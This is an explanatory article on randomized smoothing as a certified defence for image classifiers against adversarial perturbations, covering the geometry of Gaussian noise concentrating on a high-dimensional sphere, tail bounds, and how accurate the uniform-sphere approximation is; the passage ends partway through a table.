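# Why Gaussian noise in high dimensions concentrates on a sphere, and what this means for noise-based defences

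## What is randomized smoothing, and why does the length of its noise matter?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The vote counts also give a certified radius, and no change to the input smaller than that radius can alter the returned label.

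The noise is usually Gaussian. Each coordinate of the input gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. With only a few coordinates, the length of this noise vector varies widely, but with thousands of them almost every noise vector has nearly the same length, so almost all the noisy copies lie close to one large sphere around the input. This explains much of what randomized smoothing can and cannot do, though treating the noise as if it lay exactly on the sphere leads to some wrong conclusions.

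### Pictures as points

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Colour pictures need three values per pixel, so each picture has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and 150,528 in ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224. The number of values in the list is the dimension d, and the picture is a point in d-dimensional space.

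A change to the picture is also a list of d numbers, and there is more than one way to measure its size. The ℓ2 length is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two can differ greatly when d is large. Suppose we measure lengths with brightness rescaled from the usual 0–255 to 0–1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 length of 1 is then enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture, the same length changes each by about two-thirds of a step. A change of 8 steps in every coordinate has an ℓ∞ length of only 0.031, but an ℓ2 length of about 12.

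Changes this small matter because some of them can make a neural network give the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too slight to see could switch a network's label for a test picture, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. An attacker searches for it, typically by following the network's gradients, rather than choosing it at random. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the perturbation is a worst case and that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

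Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that convolutional networks (a standard design for image classification) with random weights have, under mild conditions, an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the picture. This is essentially as short as such a perturbation can be. A typical ImageNet picture has a length of about 195, measured from an all-black one, based on the average brightness and spread that Cohen and colleagues use to standardise the pictures. Dividing by √150,528 ≈ 388 gives about 0.5. The theorem leaves a constant factor open and does not cover trained networks, but 0.5 is a useful reference point for judging the size of a certified radius.

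### The procedure

Many proposed defences seemed to withstand existing attacks, but stronger attacks later broke a large share of them. A certified defence tries to avoid this by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed, however the attacker searches for one.

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any program that assigns labels to pictures. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when isotropic Gaussian noise (the same σ in every coordinate) lands on the picture. Call the probability of that winning label p_A. For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

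1. Add noise to 100 copies of the picture, classify them and note the most frequent label. This is a guess at the winner.
2. Add fresh noise to another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label. The second draw has to be fresh, because a label chosen for coming top in a sample will tend to look more popular in that sample than it really is.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p_A. The method for doing this has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a bound above the true value.
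4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius comes from a short formula:

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a value of z. In practice, the lower bound from step 3 replaces p_A. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label. The lower bound is then about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At the same noise level, a p_A of 0.5 gives a radius of zero, 0.6 gives 0.13, 0.9 gives 0.64 and 0.999 gives 1.55.

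This is the two-class version of the certificate. It also works with a thousand classes if we treat all the losing labels as one class with probability 1 − p_A. A more general version uses the runner-up's probability, p_B, and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is never smaller than the two-class radius. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler formula in their experiments because most of the votes that didn't go to the winning class went to a single runner-up.

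The base classifier has to label very noisy pictures. One trained only on clean pictures can't be expected to do this well, so it is usually trained on noisy ones. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on 2019 hardware. Getting a label alone is much faster. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds, though the procedure abstained on 12% of the test pictures. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, regard even 2,000 copies per picture as too much computation for many deployments.

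### What the guarantee covers

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, including its architecture, training and size. This is why the method scaled to ImageNet when techniques that trace a perturbation through a network layer by layer could not.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its label under a tiny perturbation, so running it on the picture without noise or a vote gives no protection. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can also push the vote close to an even split. Because the sampling procedure estimates the vote from a finite number of samples, it will then often abstain. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong winner (apart from that 0.1%), but not an abstention.

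A small certified radius does not prove that a smoothed classifier is vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label at every point of the space, even though the formula gives a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

The more serious reservations concern how people interpret a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show whether the current label is correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of 0.34 around every picture, even though the classifier is useless.

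Real classifiers show a milder form of this. In an ImageNet test at σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that 70% of pictures got a certificate at radius 0.14, but only 56% got both a certificate and the correct label, so one certificate in five went to a wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem in published results by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only pictures that are both certified and correctly labelled. Measuring it requires the correct labels, which a system in use does not have.

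The picture may also have been attacked before it arrives. If an attacker has pushed it well into the region of a wrong label, it can receive a certificate for that label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user can't tell from the existence of a certificate whether an attack took place, and they worry that talk of guarantees will produce "security theater".

A good partial reply, which Zargarbashi and colleagues build into their setup, is that distance is symmetric. If the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 1, and the attacker moved it by less than 1, then the clean picture would have received the same label, so the attack achieved nothing. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker with a known limit. Whether anyone deploying a classifier knows such a limit is still in dispute, and mathematics can't settle it. The practical value of a guarantee therefore depends mostly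 on the size of its radius. A radius of 0.14 excludes far fewer attacks than a radius of 3.

The certificate also covers only changes whose ℓ2 length is within the certified radius. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it by a few pixels changes many coordinates at once, so the ℓ2 length of the change can be large even though the picture looks the same. For attacks measured in ℓ∞, the certified radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d (surveyed in Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*). For an ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003, which is less than one brightness step.

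### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of differential privacy, a framework for answering questions about a database with enough added randomness that changing one record barely affects the distribution of answers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. The resulting system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to run on a network of ImageNet scale.

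Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and obtained a larger radius from the same votes. Cohen and colleagues then proved the formula above and named the method randomized smoothing. They also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that someone who knows only the vote probabilities cannot certify a larger ℓ2 radius.

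For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, with all the other votes going to one rival class, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of 0.28, that of Li and colleagues gives 0.95, and that of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.16. Because this last formula is tight, no one can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the base classifier than its votes.

### A long noise vector and a short radius

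The formula for the radius contains σ and p_A but not the dimension d. The length of the noise is close to σ√d, because its square is the sum of d independent squared draws, each averaging σ², which comes to about σ²d. At σ = 0.5, the radius and the noise length compare as follows.

| Data set | d | Length of the noise, σ√d | Certified radius if p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 14 | 1.16 |
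| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 28 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 194 | 1.16 |

For ImageNet, the noise is about as long as the image and about 167 times the radius it certifies. A p_A of 0.99 is fair for this comparison because it gives a radius similar to those certified in practice. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled and certified 37% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 1.0, 29% at 1.5, and none at 2.0.

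The certified radius seems surprisingly small compared with the length of the noise. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, describe the noisy copies as points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius σ√d centred on the picture. Here that radius is 194, and the base classifier gives the same label to 99 out of 100 points on the sphere. The certificate covers only 0.6% of the distance to the sphere, and because the formula is tight, no other proof from the same votes could extend it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones. This is consistent with the noise being larger than the certified radius, but it doesn't explain why that radius is near 1 rather than 20 or 0.01.

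## Why does high-dimensional Gaussian noise lie near a sphere?

The squared length of Gaussian noise averages σ²d, and in high dimensions almost every draw has a squared length close to that average. The average alone doesn't guarantee this. If a device added no noise half the time and noise of squared length 2σ²d the other half, the average would still be σ²d, but no draw would have a length near σ√d. The quickest way to prove the result for Gaussian noise is by adding up the squared coordinates. Comparing the density of the noise with the volume of space at each distance takes a little longer, but it also explains why so little noise lands near the picture, where the density is highest.

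### Adding up the coordinates

Write each coordinate of the noise vector ε as σ times a standard normal variable Z, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Pythagoras, the squared length is

‖ε‖² = σ²(Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_d²)

Each Z² has mean 1. Its variance is the mean of Z⁴ minus the square of the mean of Z², which is 3 − 1 = 2. The means add, and so do the variances because the terms are independent, so the sum in brackets has mean d and variance 2d. The squared length therefore has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d).

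The mean squared length of the noise grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, because large and small draws partly cancel. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/d), which is about 5% for MNIST, 2.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.36% for ImageNet.

To get from the squared length to the length, factor the difference of two squares:

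‖ε‖ − σ√d = (‖ε‖² − σ²d) / (‖ε‖ + σ√d)

The denominator is almost always close to 2σ√d, so the standard deviation of the length is about σ²√(2d) / (2σ√d) = σ/√2, or 0.71σ, which does not depend on d.

For Gaussian noise added to an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, the squared length has mean 37,632 and standard deviation 137. The square root of the mean is 193.99, and the square roots of the values one standard deviation below and above it are 193.64 and 194.34. The length of the noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

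Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, checked this by simulation, drawing 100 noise vectors with σ = 1 in each dimension tested. The average length was 10.10 for d = 100, 100.03 for d = 10,000 and 1,000.03 for d = 1,000,000. The variances of the length were 0.54, 0.52 and 0.44, compared with a predicted 0.5. These differences from the prediction are roughly what we would expect from samples of 100, and the variance did not tend to grow with the dimension.

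This argument depends very little on the normal distribution. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that the length stays within a constant distance of √d for any independent coordinates with mean zero, variance one and sufficiently light tails. In the extreme case, noise that adds +σ or −σ to each coordinate at random with equal probability always has length exactly σ√d.

### Density against volume

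The density of Gaussian noise at a distance r from the picture is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so it is highest at the picture itself and falls as r grows. *Willie Sutton and the multivariate normal distribution* (2011) raises the natural objection that most of the noise should then land near the centre.

The objection confuses density with probability. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a length between r and r plus a little is the density multiplied by the volume of a thin layer at that distance. In the plane the layer is a ring, and its area grows in proportion to r. In three dimensions it is a hollow ball whose volume grows as r², and in d dimensions the volume grows as r^(d−1). The probability density of the length is therefore

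p(r) ∝ r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²)

With σ = 1 this is the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom.

In high dimensions the first factor is very large, which is also why most of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. Feres (2006), in *Geometry in Very High Dimensions*, calculates that in 500 or more dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume.

For MNIST at σ = 0.5, σ√d is 14. The density of the noise is about 10^128 times higher at a distance of 7 from the origin than at 14, but a thin layer at 7 has only 2^−783, or about 10^−236, of the volume of an equally thin layer at 14. The noise is therefore about 10^108 times less likely to have a length near 7 than near 14.

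Of all the tiny balls of a given size, the one centred on the picture is still the most likely to contain the next noisy picture. But the noisy picture will almost certainly land outside it, because the space contains so many other balls of the same size. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody will ever see that sequence, because almost all the probability belongs to the vast number of sequences with roughly 600 heads.

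To find the most likely length, take the logarithm of p(r), which is (d − 1) ln r − r²/2σ² plus a constant, and set its derivative to zero:

(d − 1)/r − r/σ² = 0

The most likely length is r = σ√(d−1). For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this differs from σ√d by less than 0.001. With one coordinate, the formula gives a most likely length of zero, as a bell curve suggests, and with two it gives σ.

The two terms in the derivative are the rates at which the volume grows and the density falls. They are equal at the peak, where both are about 776 per unit of distance for ImageNet. Moving outwards by only 0.001 more than doubles the available volume and more than halves the density. These two effects almost cancel for some distance on either side of the peak.

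The second derivative measures how far:

−(d − 1)/r² − 1/σ²

At r = σ√(d−1), each term equals −1/σ², so the total is −2/σ². The logarithm of a normal density with standard deviation s has second derivative −1/s². Setting the two second derivatives equal gives s = σ/√2, which agrees with the first derivation. The length of the noise vector therefore varies less than any one of its coordinates, whose standard deviation is σ.

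This matching approximates the peak as a bell curve. For an exact bell curve, the third derivative of the logarithm would be zero, but here it is 2/(σ³√(d−1)) at the peak. This value shrinks as d grows, so the approximation is better for larger pictures.

The layer would be much thinner if the density were uniform within a ball instead of falling with distance from the centre. Over 99% of a d-dimensional ball's volume lies within 5/d of the surface, measured as a share of the radius, a result Vershynin sets as an exercise. For a ball of radius 194 with ImageNet's dimension, that layer is 0.006 thick. The Gaussian shell is hundreds of times thicker because the falling density offsets the growth in volume near the most likely distance from the centre.

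### A shell of fixed width

The exact mean length is

σ√2 · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large d this is close to σ√d · (1 − 1/(4d)). Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, note that the mean for σ = 1 is always greater than √(d − ½). This puts a limit on the spread. The variance of the length is its mean square, σ²d, minus the square of its mean, so it is below σ²/2 in every dimension.

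Increasing the number of coordinates from 1 to 150,528 raises the mean length of the noise almost 500-fold, from 0.80σ to 388σ, but raises the standard deviation of the length only from 0.60σ to 0.71σ. At σ = 0.5, the three data sets compare as follows:

| Data set | Radius of the shell, σ√d | Standard deviation of the length | Standard deviation as a share of the radius | Range that holds 99% of draws |
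|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.0 | 0.35 | 2.5% | 13.1 to 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 26.8 to 28.6 |
| ImageNet | 194.0 | 0.35 | 0.18% | 193.1 to 194.9 |

The shell is thin relative to the sphere's radius. As the dimension grows, the radius increases, but the distance between a typical noise vector and the sphere stays the same. Raising the noise level σ does not make the shell relatively thinner, because σ multiplies both the radius and the width. At σ = 1, ImageNet noise has a length of about 388 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

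The shell's width of 0.35 is tiny compared with its radius of 194, but it is nearly a third of the certified radius at this noise level, which is 1.16 when p_A is 0.99. The width therefore matters in arguments about certified radii.

### How rare are the exceptions?

A standard deviation describes typical variation. To limit the chance of an unusually long or short noise vector, we need a tail bound. The best-known one for this problem is the Gaussian annulus theorem, named after the ring-shaped region between two circles. In the form that Wegner proves, with the noise level restored, it is

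P(|‖ε‖ − σ√d| ≥ tσ) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/16), for t between 0 and √d

The proof uses the squared length. Taking σ = 1, if the length differs from √d by at least t, then the squared length differs from d by at least t√d. The squared length minus d is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, so Bernstein's inequality, a general result on such sums, bounds the probability of a deviation that large.

The theorem's bound has the right form, since it falls very fast in t and doesn't depend on d, but the constant 1/16 makes it loose. The bound exceeds 1 until t reaches about 3.3, so it is uninformative for smaller deviations. At t = 10, it limits the probability to 0.4%.

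A more general argument gives a much better constant. If we move the end of the noise vector by some distance, its length changes by at most that distance. Functions with this property are 1-Lipschitz, and Aubrun and colleagues prove that every 1-Lipschitz function of standard Gaussian noise stays close to its mean. For the length of the noise, this gives

P(|‖ε‖ − mean length| ≥ tσ) ≤ exp(−t²/2)

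Deviations above and below σ√d can also be bounded separately. *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning* (Aubrun, 2020) gives an upper bound of ½ exp(−t²/2) on the probability that the length exceeds σ√d by more than tσ.

Because this argument covers every 1-Lipschitz function, it can't make use of the fact that the length varies less than most of them. A single coordinate of the noise is also 1-Lipschitz, and its variance is σ², twice that of the length. Laurent and Massart proved sharper bounds in 2000 by working directly with the sum of squares. For any positive x,

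P(‖ε‖² ≥ σ²(d + 2√(dx) + 2x)) ≤ exp(−x)

P(‖ε‖² ≤ σ²(d − 2√(dx))) ≤ exp(−x)

When d is large and x is much smaller than d, these deviations in the squared length correspond to deviations of about σ√x in the length. The chance that the length deviates by tσ in either direction is therefore at most about exp(−t²). A normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√2 has the same exponent, so this bound can hardly be improved in this range.

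For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, t = 3 corresponds to noise whose length differs from 194 by more than 1.5. The annulus theorem gives no information about how likely this is. The chance is at most 1 in 90 by the Lipschitz bound, and at most about 1 in 3,800 by the bounds of Laurent and Massart. The bell-curve approximation, which is very accurate in this many dimensions, gives about 1 in 45,000. We therefore expect only about two of the 100,000 noisy copies used in a certificate to fall more than 1.5 from the sphere.

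### Two draws are nearly perpendicular

The noisy copies of the picture are also arranged predictably relative to one another. The inner product of two independent noise vectors, ε and ε′, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. These d products are independent, each with mean 0 and variance σ⁴, so the inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation σ²√d.

The cosine of the angle between the vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. That product is about σ²d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. A cosine of zero means a right angle, and the angle typically differs from that by about 2 degrees for MNIST, 1 degree for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 degrees for ImageNet. In the plane, two random lines meet at an average angle of 45 degrees.

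Almost all pairs of noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture give about five billion such pairs, and even the pair furthest from a right angle should be only about one degree off. The simplest bounds are far too weak to show this. Wegner proves that the cosine of the angle between two noise vectors has absolute value at least c with probability at most (2/c + 7)/√d. For ImageNet and c = 0.1, this bound is 7%, while a stronger inequality in Vershynin gives a bound below 10^−326.

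Two independent draws are nearly perpendicular and each has length about σ√d, so by Pythagoras they are about σ√(2d) apart. Their difference is also Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ√2 in each coordinate, so the results above apply with σ√2 in place of σ. This gives the same distance without using angles, and shows that its standard deviation is about σ. In Wegner's simulation with σ = 1 and d = 100,000, the distance had an average of 447.35 and a variance of 1.08, compared with 447.21 and 1 from the formulas.

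For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, any two noisy copies of a picture are about 274 apart, although each is only 194 from the original. The copies do not cluster, and each is usually closer to the original than to any other copy.

A noise vector is also nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Its component along that direction is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. ImageNet noise with a length of 194 therefore typically moves the picture only about 0.5 along a given adversarial perturbation. The rest of the noise is perpendicular to the perturbation.

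### Concentration of measure

The general phenomenon is called concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent variables, but not too strongly on any one, is nearly constant. Paul Lévy found an early case on the surface of a sphere. Among regions of a given area, the round cap has the shortest boundary, so in high dimensions almost the whole sphere lies very close to any region that covers half of it. Aubrun and colleagues' version of this result shows that on a sphere of radius 1 with ImageNet's dimension, all but 0.03% of the surface lies within 0.01 of such a region. In the early 1970s Vitali Milman recognised that the same principle applied far beyond Lévy's example and made it a standard tool of geometry.

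Physicists had already encountered the Gaussian case in the theory of gases. When the total energy of a gas of identical molecules is fixed, the list of all their velocities is a point on a sphere in a space with three dimensions per molecule. When the gas can exchange energy with its surroundings, the velocities follow a Gaussian distribution. With enough molecules, the two descriptions give nearly the same predictions because points drawn from the Gaussian lie close to the sphere.

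A much harder problem was whether the shell keeps a constant width when the coordinates depend on one another. Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki raised it for log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms. These include every Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on any bounded convex shape. The thin-shell conjecture was that if such a distribution has mean zero and variance one in every direction, the standard deviation of the length stays below a fixed constant, however many dimensions there are. *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) describes how Guan first showed that this standard deviation grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of d. Klartag and Lehec (2025) then proved the full conjecture in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*.

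*Optimal MM∗ bounds for convex bodies* (2026) reports that Chen and Klartag have since found the best possible constant. The variance of the squared length is at most 8d, compared with 2d for Gaussian noise. Noise with independent exponential coordinates, shifted to have mean zero, reaches this limit. Its shell is about twice as wide as the Gaussian one, but the width does not grow with the dimension.

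## How accurate is the uniform-sphere approximation?

The uniform-sphere approximation replaces Gaussian noise with a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius σ√d. Its probabilities for how far the noise moves an ImageNet picture along one fixed direction are correct to within about two in a million. But when an event depends on all 150,528 coordinates of the noise, the approximation can give it probability 1 when its true probability is 0, or the reverse.

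### Length and direction

The density of Gaussian noise at a point depends only on the point's distance from the centre. Rotations don't change distances, so they leave the distribution unchanged, and noise vectors of any given length are equally likely to point in any direction. The noise is therefore a product of two independent parts:

ε = R · U

Here R is the length and U is a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius 1. Ghaffari and Walker (2018), in *Optimal Transportation of Multivariate Distributions using Copulas*, use the fact that every distribution unchanged by rotation splits in this way. Such distributions differ only in the distribution of R.

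The approximation keeps U and replaces R with the constant σ√d. In code, this means drawing Gaussian noise and rescaling it to length σ√d, which multiplies every coordinate by σ√d/R. For ImageNet, this factor typically differs from 1 by only 0.18%.

All the error in the approximation comes from the length of the noise vector, because the distribution of its direction U is exact. Any answer that depends only on direction is therefore exact too. For instance, the angle between two noise vectors has the same distribution under Gaussian noise and uniform-sphere noise.

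### One coordinate

Many questions about a classifier involve the noise along a single direction, such as a given adversarial perturbation. By symmetry we can rotate the space until this direction becomes the first axis, so it is enough to study the first coordinate, x. For Gaussian noise, x is normal with standard deviation σ. For a uniform point on the sphere its density is

f(x) ∝ (1 − x²/(σ²d))^((d−3)/2), for x between −σ√d and σ√d

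This is the simplest case of a formula in Jiang and Ma (2017), *Distances between Random Orthogonal Matrices and Independent Normals*. The exponent comes from the sphere's geometry. The points with first coordinate x form a smaller sphere of radius √(σ²d − x²), whose size is proportional to that radius to the power d − 2. A thin slab of fixed thickness, perpendicular to the first axis, cuts a wider band from the surface near the poles because the surface there is more nearly parallel to the slab. This cancels one power of the radius, leaving d − 3. The rescaled coordinate (1 + x/(σ√d))/2, which runs from 0 to 1, has a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2.

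The density is highest at the ends with two coordinates and flat with three. *Hermite-Fisher bounds and stability for min-entropy power inequalities* (2026) treats these distributions as a family that is uniform at d = 3 and approaches the Gaussian as d grows. The limit is Gaussian because (1 − a/n)^n approaches e^(−a) for large n, so the formula above approaches exp(−x²/2σ²).

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, credit Poincaré with proving that the density converges uniformly to the normal one, but this credit is doubtful. Johnson (2018), in *Entropy and a generalisation of "Poincare's Observation"*, traces the observation back to an 1866 paper by Mehler, and reports that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman thought the earliest reference in the probability literature was in Borel's work. Many authors now call the observation the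 Poincaré–Borel result.

To see how large the error is, write z = x/σ and expand the ratio of the two densities in powers of 1/d. To first order,

sphere density / Gaussian density ≈ 1 − (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4d)

The ratio exceeds 1 when x is between 0.74σ and 2.33σ from zero, on either side, so the sphere puts slightly too much probability in these two bands and slightly too little in the centre and the tails. Integrating the excess over both bands gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is about 0.35/d, or 1 in 9,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1 in 430,000 for ImageNet.

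If the decision boundary is flat, only the probability that x stays below some threshold matters. The uniform-sphere approximation changes this probability by at most about 0.14/d, or roughly one in a million for ImageNet. When p_A is 0.99, estimating it from 100,000 noisy copies gives a standard error of 0.0003, so sampling causes far more uncertainty than the approximation does.

The lighter tails also show up in the excess kurtosis, which compares a variable's average fourth power with that of a normal variable of the same variance. It is zero for a normal variable and negative for one with lighter tails. Jiang and Ma's moment formulas give the average fourth power of a coordinate on the sphere of radius 1 as 3/(d(d+2)). Since the coordinate's variance is 1/d, its excess kurtosis is −6/(d+2), which is −0.002 for CIFAR-10 and −0.00004 for ImageNet.

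The uniform-sphere approximation changes the quantiles of the noise along any fixed direction very little. In d dimensions, the quantile at z standard deviations moves by about −(z³ − 3z)/(4d) standard deviations. The 99th percentile, which is 2.326σ for Gaussian noise, falls by 0.0005σ for CIFAR-10 and by 0.00001σ for ImageNet. Between the median and about the 96th percentile, the quantiles move outwards by a similarly small amount.

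The two densities differ substantially only far into the tails. The sphere's density drops to about 40% of the Gaussian's at 7.5σ for MNIST, 10.5σ for CIFAR-10 and 28σ for ImageNet. A component that large will not appear in an experiment with 100,000 noisy copies.

### Several coordinates at once

A classifier might look at a patch of the picture, or respond to noise along several directions. Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, proved a bound for any k coordinates of a uniform point on the sphere. For k up to d − 4, the total variation distance from k independent normal variables is at most

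(k + 3)/(d − k − 3)

This bound covers every event that depends only on those k coordinates. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2020), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, reduced it by a factor of more than two, to 1 − √(1 − (k+2)/d).

Their proof first reduces the k-dimensional problem to one dimension. The k coordinates form a vector that again splits into a length and an independent, uniform direction. The direction has the same distribution under both kinds of noise, so the two can differ only in the distribution of the vector's length. With σ = 1, the squared length has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom under Gaussian noise. On the sphere, it is d times a Beta variable with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. The proof then compares these two distributions.

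Dümbgen and colleagues bound the ratio of the two distributions' densities, which gives more information than a bound on total variation distance. In ImageNet's dimension, no event that depends on a single coordinate is more than 1.00001 times as likely on the sphere as under Gaussian noise. This is useful for rare events. If an event has probability one in a billion under Gaussian noise, a total variation distance of two in a million would still allow it to be 2,000 times as likely on the sphere, but the bound on the ratio rules that out. There is no such bound in the other direction, because a coordinate can exceed σ√d under Gaussian noise but not on the sphere.

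They also found that a slightly smaller sphere, of radius σ√(d−2), gives a better bound, with k/(d−2) in place of (k+2)/d. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the radius is only 0.0013 smaller. The bounds and the actual distance for a single coordinate, in parts per million, are as follows.

| Data set | Diaconis and Freedman | Dümbgen and colleagues, radius σ√d | Dümbgen and colleagues, radius σ√(d−2) | Actual distance, radius σ√d |
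|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,128 | 1,915 | 640 | 447 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,304 | 488 | 163 | 114 |
| ImageNet | 27 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The smaller sphere improves the bound on the distance threefold, but it reduces the distance itself by only about a tenth, from 0.35/d to 0.32/d. It mainly lowers the largest density ratio, from about 1 + 1.5/d to 1 + 0.5/d. Either radius is accurate enough for images.

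Some sources state the Diaconis–Freedman bound with an extra factor of 2. Johnson gives it as 2(k+3)/(d−k−3) because he measures the distance between densities f and g by the integral of |f − g|, which is exactly twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Both densities integrate to 1, so the regions where f > g and where g > f each contribute that difference once. Jiang and Ma also use the doubled definition, under which the greatest possible distance is 2 instead of 1. Chatterjee and Meckes, in *Multivariate Normal Approximation Using Exchangeable Pairs*, define the distance without the doubling but quote the bound with the 2, so their bound is true but twice as large as necessary.

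Diaconis and Freedman's theorem also covers other rotationally symmetric noise. Any k coordinates of such noise are close to a mixture of Gaussians, whose noise levels are distributed like the length of the noise divided by √d. If the length is nearly constant, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian. The device that adds no noise half the time and noise of squared length 2σ²d the other half is a counterexample to this near-constancy, even if it chooses the direction at random. One coordinate of its noise is zero half the time and close to normal with standard deviation 1.41σ the rest of the time, so checking even a single coordinate would be enough to detect that the noise isn't Gaussian.

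However, agreement in a few coordinates is weak evidence about the noise as a whole. Dümbgen and Zerial show that most low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional distribution look Gaussian if its draws have nearly constant length and pairs of independent draws are nearly perpendicular. Noise that adds +σ or −σ to each coordinate meets both conditions. It looks Gaussian along most directions, even though each coordinate takes only two values. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against believing that data are multivariate normal "only because several projections of the data 'look normal'".

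### A fixed share of the coordinates

On the sphere, the squares of the coordinates must add up to σ²d, so when one square is larger, the rest must have a smaller sum. Jiang and Ma's moment formulas imply that the squares of any two coordinates have a correlation of −1/(d−1). For ImageNet this is about −0.000007, far too weak to notice in a single pair. But the effect accumulates over many coordinates, because the number of pairs among k coordinates grows roughly as k².

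With σ = 1, the sum of k squared coordinates has mean k under both kinds of noise. Its variance is 2k under Gaussian noise and 2k(d − k)/(d + 2) on the sphere. In high dimensions, the standard deviation on the sphere is therefore about √(1 − k/d) times the Gaussian one. This factor is close to 1 for a single pixel but about 0.71 for half of the coordinates, however large the image.

For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the noise in half the coordinates has a length of about 137. The standard deviation of that length is 0.35 for Gaussian noise and 0.25 for uniform noise on the sphere, a difference that would be obvious over many draws.

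When k and d are both large, the two sums of squares are close to normal, so the total variation distance is easy to calculate and depends only on k/d.

| Share of coordinates, k/d | Diaconis and Freedman's bound | Dümbgen and colleagues' bound | Actual distance for large d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
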